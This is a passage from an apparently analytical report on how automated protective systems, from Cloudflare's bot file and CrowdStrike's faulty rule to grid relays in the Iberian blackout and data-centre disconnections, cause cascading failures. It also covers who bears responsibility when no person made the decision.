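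The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the new file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 takes more than a doubling. Its newer proxy could not handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older proxy, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so rules that blocked bots also blocked legitimate visitors. Customers on the older proxy whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

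| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors (the report's opening gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff move two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the bot file is the trigger and work on restoring an old version |
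| 14:24 | Staff stop the release of new files and test the old one successfully |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Staff needed two hours to find the cause, partly because the symptoms resembled an attack. Cloudflare was updating its database in stages, and the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part it ran on. So the network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which is unusual for an internal fault. Then Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, coincidentally went down too, and some of the team suspected that someone was attacking both. In the internal chat, staff worried about Aisuru, the source of several recent floods of hostile traffic.

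Many customers could not take back control during the outage because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, the company's tool for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed. A shop whose rule was blocking real buyers could turn the rule off only if someone was already logged in or had set up API access.

The model never received a usable file, so it did not misjudge a threat. On the older proxy, zeros stood for missing scores, but fixed rules treated them as real scores, just as a controller might read a dead connection as an empty tank. The machine learning still mattered, because a detector that has to keep up with changing bots needs constant new data, and each delivery could be faulty.

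### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The larger outage came sixteen months earlier, and the part that failed contained no learned model. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program on customers' computers that detects and blocks attacks. The company sends it small files of detection rules between full software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as heuristics "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI.

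In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the 21st input, it read memory past the end of the 20-item list and crashed.

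CrowdStrike had a program to catch faulty rules before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it approved the file. This was a small common-cause failure, because the check and the rule relied on the same wrong definition. Several earlier rules of the same type had worked in the field, but that was no evidence that a rule using the last input would work.

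The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so its crash took the whole computer down. The release began at 04:09 UTC. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that it affected machines that were online and received the file before 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were far wider than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers include large enterprises. Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services among the victims and puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

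At a hearing in Congress two months later, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update. *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) records the answer of Adam Meyers, the company's witness: "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process." Meyers explained that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates every day as a standard procedure and had sent this one to all customers in one session. The difference between an AI and a standard procedure was small for customers such as airlines, because nobody there would have approved the file in either case.

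The two outages differed most in how people ended them. Cloudflare's servers could still receive files, so one good file restored most traffic within minutes. CrowdStrike could stop sending the bad file, but many of the crashed computers kept restarting and could not fetch a new one, so Microsoft posted instructions for repairing them by hand. Getting about 99% of the sensors back online took until 29 July, ten days after the crash. A vendor can therefore undo a mistake centrally only if the affected machines can still receive the fix.

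### Fast updates and staged ones

Security companies release updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A rule that blocks a new attack is useless to a customer who receives it after the attack. In a staged release, the vendor sends the update to a small group first, then waits and checks for trouble before sending it to larger groups, which stay unprotected for longer as a result.

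A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that an update crashes every machine that receives it, a the chance per hour that the new attack compromises a machine without the update, and D the delay in hours. For each machine that waits, staging prevents a crash with probability q and allows a compromise with probability of about a × D. Staging is the better choice when

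cost of a compromise ÷ cost of a crash < q ÷ (a × D)

CrowdStrike releases 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. Suppose one of those 4,000 is disastrous, so q is 0.00025, and the attack reaches one unprotected machine in a million each hour. With a one-hour delay, the right-hand side is 250, so staging is worthwhile unless a compromised machine costs more than 250 times as much as a crashed one. A full day's delay lowers the limit to about 10, which a serious ransomware infection could easily exceed. Against a fast worm that compromises 1% of unprotected machines an hour, even a one-hour delay gives a limit of 0.025, and the vendor should release the update at once.

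These figures are invented, apart from the number of updates, but they suggest that how long the stages last matters more than whether a vendor uses them. Faults that crash computers show up fast. The CrowdStrike rule took effect the next time Windows reported the kind of activity it covered, so a first group of test machines would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. But the same test would miss a rule that wrongly blocks a program used only at the end of the month.

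Vendors have used the fast route for changes that were not urgent. The CrowdStrike update was meant to gather data on new threat techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Cloudflare's file was a routine refresh. The clearest example is Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, described in another report (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, the company needed a larger memory buffer, which engineers released gradually. They noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger buffer, and turned the tool off through a separate system that reached every server within seconds. This second change did not protect customers, and it exposed an old error in the older proxy's code. The outage did not involve a learned model. For about 25 minutes, customers who accounted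 for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had failing sites.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare admitted in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had long released its software in stages, but not its configuration changes. The speed also benefits customers, whose own new security rules reach 90% of the servers within seconds. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release was "rarely necessary". It also found that the November failure need not have reached customers. The module could have rejected the bad file and used safe defaults, and the proxy could have let traffic through when the module failed.

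Cloudflare had made these changes by the spring of 2026, according to its follow-up report, also titled *Code Orange*. Most internal configuration changes now go out in steps, with automatic rollback if errors rise. If a system can't read a new file, it keeps the last good one. If it has no good file, it follows a decision the responsible team made beforehand, either to pass traffic with less checking or to stop it. The bot detector passes traffic. This is sensible for a shop, but a bank under attack might prefer to stop traffic. The December report suggested that some services would probably let customers choose.

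CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, checks the number of inputs and releases rules in stages. Customers can also control when they receive them, which returns some authority to them, but each would prefer that others go first. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) compares those who choose to go first to guinea pigs. If all hospitals wait, no early group contains a hospital's unusual mix of software. Cloudflare's December fault affected only sites that combined the older proxy with a particular set of rules, so a test group without that combination would not have revealed it. Cloudflare releases changes to its own employees first and then to customers who pay nothing, so those customers bear more of the risk.

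Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates in stages and monitor the effects, according to the company's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It is also working with vendors to move their products out of the kernel, so that a crash in one of them would no longer take Windows down. Geller found in March 2026 that this was probably still years from completion. The move may also weaken protection. Software in the kernel can stop a malicious program before it does anything, but software outside the kernel detects the program only after it has started. Software outside the kernel also runs more slowly and is easier for an attacker to disable.

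### The case for central authority

Despite the two outages, there is a good case for letting a vendor decide. In written testimony for the 2024 hearing, Meyers (2024) compared CrowdStrike's network to community immunity in public health. Customers' computers send the company trillions of events a day, and it uses what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. Meyers was defending the company's product, but the mechanism is real. A waterworks that faces a new attack without such a network can learn only from its own records, and it may have no staff who can interpret them.

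Small operators also have few people to act on a warning, and many small utilities lack even the expert volunteers that the Dutch institute could call on. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry group's report from November 2026, argues that attackers with AI now find and target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and calls on the US government to support AI-enabled defence in OT and better resilience when systems fail.

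The weakness of the immunity argument is that the same channel also carries mistakes. Nobody at the receiving end has to approve a new rule, so a faulty rule can reach every customer within minutes, just as a correct one does. Independent operators would make more mistakes in total, probably many more, but at different times. An airline whose computers are down can rebook passengers through a partner, unless the partner bought the same product and has also failed.

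In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) extend this concern to AI in critical infrastructure generally. They argue that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it, and that investment is concentrated in a handful of companies. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which brought security problems they still struggle with. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that provide them increasingly use AI. If a grid operator relied on an AI service to restore power, and the service's data centre relied on that grid, a long blackout could disable both. Cloudflare had a similar problem on a smaller scale when its staff could not reach some repair tools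 because the tools depended on Cloudflare's own failed services.

Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now because they expect changes to become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into these systems. The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages support their point about concentration and show that the problem doesn't depend on AI being clever or unpredictable. Cloudflare's response is some evidence against the claim that such dependence is hard to correct, because the company rebuilt its release process in about half a year. But Cloudflare owned the whole system and had just suffered its worst outage since 2019. A utility that buys its protection from a vendor lacks that access and usually lacks the same incentive.

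### Losing the ability to take over

The Carnegie paper also predicts that AI will replace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. An operator can have full legal authority to override a system but be unable to do so because they lack practice or because no remaining colleagues remember how the plant ran before AI.

*Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, describes how this could happen even if AI proves less capable than expected. Young people avoid long training for jobs they expect to vanish, employers stop offering the training, and the skill disappears before machines can fully replace it. Price cites the precedent of COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few programmers learn. When 24 million Americans lost their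 jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running.

Price gives no figures for control-room staff, so the comparison supports the worry about training but doesn't measure the risk in plants. Operators may be in a worse position than retired programmers, who can study the code for a day before touching it, because an operator who takes over a distillation column may have only minutes. Plants automated from the start will also have no retired experts to call.

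Price proposes programmes to maintain essential skills through a kind of reserve force of critical workers. Cloudflare has tried something similar within the company. Before the outages, only a handful of its staff could bypass its normal security controls in an emergency, and only for a few tools. The company built backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026, so they would know how to use it under pressure.

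Customers also need to practise for outages. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected organisations, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them and whether anyone planned to reverse them. A company that routes its traffic around Cloudflare gets its website back but loses Cloudflare's filtering, and during an outage a tired administrator may make that choice alone. A small waterworks can't hold a drill for 200 people, but it could run the pumps by hand for one shift every few months, with the vendor's software disconnected, to find out what its staff have forgotten how to do.

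## How does one automatic shutdown set off the next?

The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages spread because one faulty file reached many machines. Protective devices can also set each other off without sharing any part. When one device disconnects the equipment it protects, other equipment takes over the work and may exceed its own limits, so its protective device disconnects it too. This is a cascading failure, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and it can happen even when every device works as designed.

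Suppose three power lines to a city carry 80 megawatts (MW) each, and each line has a relay that disconnects it if it carries more than 110 MW. If a falling tree cuts one line, its load moves to the other two, which now carry 120 MW each. Their relays disconnect them to prevent overheating, and the city loses all 240 MW. If the lines had carried 70 MW each, the remaining two would have carried 105 MW each after the tree fell, and nobody would have lost power.

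Under the N-1 rule, operators run the grid so that it can lose any one line or generator and stay within its limits, but a second loss may come before they have readjusted. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line out of service. Generation in one part of the system then fell unexpectedly, and within minutes overloads were growing on the rest of the grid, according to *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

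### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose each trip causes r further trips on average. The first trip then causes r more, those cause r² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Further trips per trip (r) | Expected total | Share of incidents that end after the first trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

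The total climbs steeply as r approaches 1. Lowering r from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents an average of 90 trips per incident, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents a third of a trip. The last column assumes that the number of further trips follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for rare, independent events. Even when r is 0.99, more than a third of incidents end with the first trip, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence that a system is safe.

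If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the formula fails. The cascade may then continue until nothing is left to trip. The model keeps r constant. In a real grid, each loss can push the remaining equipment closer to its limits, and an effective countermeasure can lower r partway through. The model also gives the loss of a small solar farm the same weight as the loss of a nuclear reactor. It treats each trip as the result of an earlier one, so it doesn't cover devices that react to the same disturbance at once.

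### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. In slides on the findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. Ordinary protective devices with no learned model triggered the disconnections that investigators could explain.

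The trouble began half an hour earlier, when power and voltage started to oscillate across the grid. Voltages in Spain's 400 kV network fell as low as 375 kV. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and Portugal and switching extra lines into service. Because the voltage was then too low, they also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage when connected. These steps worked but tended to raise the voltage, as Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, acknowledged in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Its operators also asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

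| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar panels trip | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
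| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The lines to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses | |

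The collapse came only 27 seconds after the Granada trip. The Granada loss was 355 MW, according to both the panel's slides and Red Eléctrica's slides, *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025). At least one news summary gives 335 MW, which is probably a typing error. The size of the last group is less certain, but the fall in frequency suggests that it was more than 1,100 MW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), an account of the panel's earlier factual report.

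The three successive groups of trips grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW. In the branching model, that makes r about 2.0 and then 1.3, well into the range where a cascade doesn't die out by itself. This is a rough reading because, when the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it still did not know why the Badajoz plants and most of the later ones had tripped.

### Why each loss raised the voltage

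When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls. The Iberian grid's frequency fell, but its voltage rose at the same time because the grid had also lost equipment that was holding the voltage down.

Grid voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage:

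reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it generates. If 500 MW of such plants cut their output, the grid loses about 100 Mvar of absorption while the voltage is already rising. Red Eléctrica's slides list 165 Mvar for the 355 MW Granada trip, more than twice the amount this ratio gives, probably because the disconnected transformers had been absorbing reactive power too.

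Lightly loaded lines also raised the voltage. A long high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes voltage up, and uses it up only under heavy load. As generators in the southwest disconnected, the lines that had carried their power north carried less, and the voltage rose further. The earlier cut in exports had the same effect.

A plant that controls voltage actively would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. Almost every other country with many wind and solar plants switched to active control 10 to 20 years ago, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry. Conventional plants in Spain were already required to control voltage, but the panel found that several large ones fell short of this requirement.

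As the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected blocks of consumers to make up for the shortage of generation. It worked as designed in both countries, but disconnecting consumers also takes load off the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI concludes that this may have made the overvoltage worse. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, but the rise in voltage follows from ordinary physics. Load shedding can't have started the collapse, because the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid when the shedding began.

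Another automatic control hindered the rescue. To damp the oscillations, operators had set the direct-current link to send a constant 1,000 MW to France, so it kept exporting while Spain ran out of generation. It was the last connection to fail.

### Trips that came too early and reactors that came too late

The transformer near Granada tripped while the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. The overvoltage was on the transformer's other side, in a 220 kV network that collected power from wind and solar plants. According to EPRI, the voltage on the 400 kV side probably rose too fast for the tap changer, a mechanism that adjusts the ratio between the two sides in steps. For example, a transformer set to turn 380 kV into 230 kV would turn 418 kV into 253 kV until the tap changer adjusted, which is above the 220 kV grid's normal maximum of 245 kV.

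Red Eléctrica described the same effect from earlier that day. Shortly after 11:00, the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places, and railway transformers at two substations tripped although the grid voltage was within its range. Red Eléctrica inferred that the transformers' owner had not adjusted the taps quickly enough. Red Eléctrica and the power companies disagree about who should have prevented such trips, but they agree on the mechanism, which makes it more credible.

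Many other plants had settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Some devices tripped instantly, without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. Some measured the voltage away from the point where the plant joins the grid, so they could trip even when the voltage at that point was acceptable. Power Magazine adds that some plants had trip thresholds below the legal limits.

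Even with correct settings, generators would have had little voltage margin before disconnecting. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At the top of its permitted range, the grid was therefore at most 5 kV below the voltage above which generators could legally disconnect. EPRI (2025) put typical settings for renewable plants at this voltage level slightly higher, at about 444 kV (1.11 times the nominal voltage) for one second.

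Meanwhile, at 12:32, Spain was using about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, and they ran out of time. A simple controller that connects a reactor above a set voltage could have acted within seconds, without AI. EPRI notes that the French grid operator has automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

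The panel therefore asked for better settings, so that fewer generators trip on brief spikes, and for more automation, starting with the reactors. These recommendations are compatible because disconnecting a generator during an overvoltage protects it but raises the voltage for nearby equipment, while connecting a reactor lowers the voltage across the surrounding grid. Before automating an action, designers need to know how it affects the rest of the system as well as the equipment it protects.

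The panel also recommended that renewable plants control voltage actively, that Spain adopt the 420 kV ceiling, and that grid operators investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation. All its recommendations are voluntary. Its simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the European grid. Inertia from heavy spinning turbines slows changes in frequency, and a popular explanation for the blackout was that Spain had too few of these turbines.

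There is still disagreement over which weakness mattered most. Red Eléctrica (2025) wanted a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections, which implies that the main weakness was in the plants. EPRI considers weak voltage control across the whole system more important, and counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. The panel named no single cause, and the Granada trip supports that view because it involved both a fast rise in grid voltage and a transformer that could not adjust quickly enough.

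### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large electricity consumers have automatic protection too. When the voltage dips or jumps, a data centre can move its servers to batteries and its own generators. A commentary in Power Magazine explains that switching costs the owner nothing, while losing servers is very expensive, so owners choose settings that respond to small voltage changes. Developers then copied the same designs across sites, and many data centres now leave the grid at the same moment. Preset voltage limits trigger the switch, even where the servers run AI.

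The largest case so far on the grid of PJM, which serves much of the eastern United States, happened in Virginia on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and the local utility, Dominion. At 07:56 a wire pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Breakers isolated the 230 kV line within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), then automatically reconnected it several times. This is standard practice because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so each reconnection disturbed the voltage again.

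At 07:56:33, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. The loss of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect at 07:57:40. The branching model doesn't describe the first drop, which was mostly data centres reacting to the same fault. The second drop was a true cascade because it would not have happened without the first.

The second drop was 0.37 times the first. If further drops had followed at the same ratio, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW. PJM puts it at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two recorded drops, and no third group of data centres disconnected. Automatic trips and operators together stopped the cascade. Capacitors, which raise the voltage, tripped automatically, and operators connected reactors at 07:59. PJM restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres returned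 within half an hour.

PJM's operating committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Their combined effect is hard to predict from their individual size. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation for the US reliability regulator, describes an earlier event in which about 60 separate data-centre loads, none larger than 85 MW, dropped out at 25 to 30 substations.

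That regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), counted two drops of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, the American Public Power Association reports. NERC puts a February 2025 drop at 1,800 MW, according to Utility Dive, while PJM puts what appears to be the same drop at about 1,500 MW. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about such loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports NERC's warning that the disconnections can happen faster than operators can respond.

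A drop in demand has also shut down generators in Texas. In December 2022, a transformer failed and nearly 400 crypto miners, data centres and oil and gas sites disconnected from the grid, according to the Miami Herald. The surplus of nearly 1,700 MW forced 112 MW of generation to shut down. The Texas grid operator has identified at least 26 cases since 2023 in which data centres and crypto miners suddenly disconnected.

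Binding rules are still to come. Federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first standards for these loads by the end of 2026, but PJM says those will not set minimum voltage limits within which a data centre must stay connected, and expects such limits in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) describes a NERC draft that would use the Texas rules as a baseline. The Texas rules also govern how data centres reconnect, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning too quickly would disturb the grid again.

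### What AI would change

AI caused none of these cascades. Ordinary protective devices were enough to black out two countries, so replacing AI with fixed rules would not remove the danger. AI could still change how fast cascades spread and how well engineers can predict them.

In Virginia, the two drops in load were 67 seconds apart. Software that recognised the rising voltage could have connected reactors in that time, more than a minute before the operators did. But a faster or more sensitive data-centre protection system could have disconnected the second group sooner, leaving no time for anyone to help. Whether speed helps depends on whether the automatic action relieves the rest of the system or adds to the strain on it.

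Learned models would also be harder to include in engineers' studies of cascades. EPRI notes that it is already difficult to represent the protection and control of so many devices in grid simulations. An engineer can enter a fixed threshold as a number and a delay, but would need the learned model itself to simulate it, and would have to repeat the study after every retraining. However, fixed rules are predictable only if someone has checked them, and in Spain many of the faulty settings were found after the blackout.

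Several automatic defences can also respond to the same problem without allowing for each other. Suppose n controllers measure the same voltage error and act at the same moment, and each one corrects a fraction k of it. Then

new error = (1 − n × k) × old error

Suppose the voltage is 10 kV too high and each controller corrects a fraction k of the error. One controller with k = 1 removes the error. Two such controllers acting together push the voltage 10 kV too low, then 10 kV too high, and the swings continue indefinitely. Three push it 20 kV too low and then 40 kV too high. With k = 0.2, the same three controllers reduce the error to 4 kV and then 1.6 kV. Engineers can choose a safe k only if they know how many controllers there are. EPRI therefore warns that automatic reactor switching needs careful sizing and placement. Coordination would be harder among trained defences from different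 vendors, because each vendor may not know what the others have installed.

On a computer network, the burden that passes from one machine to the next is lost service. When security software isolates a server, the computers that depend on it fail to connect and try again repeatedly, which can look like an attack. If d computers depend on the server and the software wrongly isolates each with probability p, then

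r = d × p

With 200 dependent computers and a probability of one in 500, r is 0.4. If the server is a domain controller that 5,000 computers depend on, the same software isolates ten more. Most of those would be laptops that no other machine depends on, so the chain would probably stop there unless one of them is another important server. Containment is therefore most likely to spread when it cuts off a service that many computers need.

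Analysts can also mistake an automatic defence for an attack, as they did with Defender's restrictions in the incident that Enriquez described. A second automatic system could make the same mistake in seconds. Containment could disrupt a physical plant by cutting off a computer that carries sensor readings. Reset data seem to have caused a similar disruption at the Hatch nuclear plant, without any AI.

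AI may also have an advantage over a relay, which cannot account for the effects of its trip elsewhere. If an agent like that of Gao and colleagues included in its simulations the services that other machines need, it could avoid the isolations most likely to cause further failures. It would still have to predict how other companies' defences would react.

The simulations and lab trials by Gao, Nyberg, Barbieri and their colleagues measured how well a defence handles an attack, but not how often one automatic action provokes another. Researchers could measure that on a test network like the one Nyberg and colleagues used. They would install two separately developed defences, isolate one server by hand with no attacker present, and count the isolations that follow. Repeating the test with different servers would give an estimate of r for each and show which ones the software should never cut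 off by itself.

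## Who is answerable when no person made the decision?

After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the grid operator and the power companies disagreed about who should have prevented trips like the one near Granada. Nobody ordered that trip, but engineers had chosen the settings beforehand, so investigators could look for whoever chose them badly. With a learned model, it is harder to trace a bad choice to a person, because no engineer wrote down the limit at which the model acts. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when something causes harm and nobody seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame.

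### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that a manufacturer is responsible when an ordinary machine fails in normal use, but that responsibility passes to anyone who ignores the manual. Both judgements assume that whoever is responsible could have predicted the machine's behaviour and prevented the harm. The assumption fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

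The responsibility gap widens as programmers give up more control. An engineer can find and correct a written rule that causes harm, but a trained neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. A machine that learns by trial and error in live use has to make some mistakes to learn, so errors are part of its normal operation.

Few protective systems in use today are as far beyond their makers' control as Matthias's argument assumes. A relay or a fixed pressure trip leaves no responsibility gap of this kind. Microsoft keeps more control over Defender than he assumes, because it tests the detectors before they can act. The experimental detector in *CANDI* comes closer to the case he describes, because it updates itself while it runs.

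In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that blame is only part of the problem. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame or punish | A model isolates a hospital server after an input that no test covered |
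| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | An analyst can see that software disabled an account but not why |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the action to citizens | A public water company can't tell residents why a supplier's software stopped the pumps |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is their job | Two teams each assume that the other told the security software about planned work |

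A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If an insurer pays the hospital, for instance, the staff may never learn why the server went down. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that a single technical or legal fix will work. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. Many relays fail the first condition because they respond to danger to the equipment they protect but not to a city's need for power.

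### People chose the settings

The main reply to Matthias is that people made the important decisions earlier. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) argues that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. Nobody has to release or install a system whose behaviour they can't predict. A company that lets such a system isolate its servers is responsible for taking that risk, even though it made none of the individual decisions to isolate a server.

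This reply fits most automatic protection well, because the people who set it up often know roughly how often it will be wrong. In the earlier example of the cost rule, a missed attack costs 20 times as much as a needless laptop isolation. At the threshold, a manager who applies the rule accepts up to 20 needless isolations for each correct one. The manager doesn't know which employees' laptops will be isolated, but people hold a driver who speeds past a school responsible even though the driver doesn't know which child might step into the road.

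People can know a system's average error rate without foreseeing every kind of error it might make. Customers could not have learned from Microsoft's 99% precision figure that Defender might disable all 18 accounts in a network, as it did in Enriquez's lab. Before that test, Microsoft could perhaps have called the outcome unforeseeable. Now that Enriquez has published the result, a vendor or customer that keeps the same design is accepting a known risk. An accountability gap that depends on ignorance can therefore close once someone has investigated the first failure.

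The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a harder difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to single out anyone who deserves the blame for all of it. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, resulted from several mistakes and a routine release procedure. Each may have been unremarkable by itself, but together they caused billions of dollars in losses. The reply to Matthias is therefore more convincing for companies than for individuals. A company can answer for the combined result of its employees' work, even if no single employee did anything that deserves more than a reprimand.

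### Blame on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can wrongly take the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved no AI. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because they concluded from the instruments that there was too much water. A light on the panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They made a serious mistake, but they were relying on misleading instruments that other people had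 designed, and the phrase "operator error" leaves that out.

The supervisor of containment software can end up in a similar position. In the QNET case, Defender completed the isolation 26 seconds after deciding on it, so a supervisor would have had at most that long to stop a mistaken one. Alerts also compete for the supervisor's attention. At 24,000 a day, the lowest figure in the study that Prinos and Brush cite, one arrives every 3.6 seconds on average. The records would show that a qualified person was on duty and did not intervene. Blaming that person would be fair only if they had the authority to stop the action and enough information and time to see that it was wrong.

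### A data migration mistaken for ransomware

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose a method for dividing responsibility after an autonomous defence makes a mistake. They borrow much of it from the law on self-driving cars. They demonstrate it on hypothetical cases, and no real security team has tried it.

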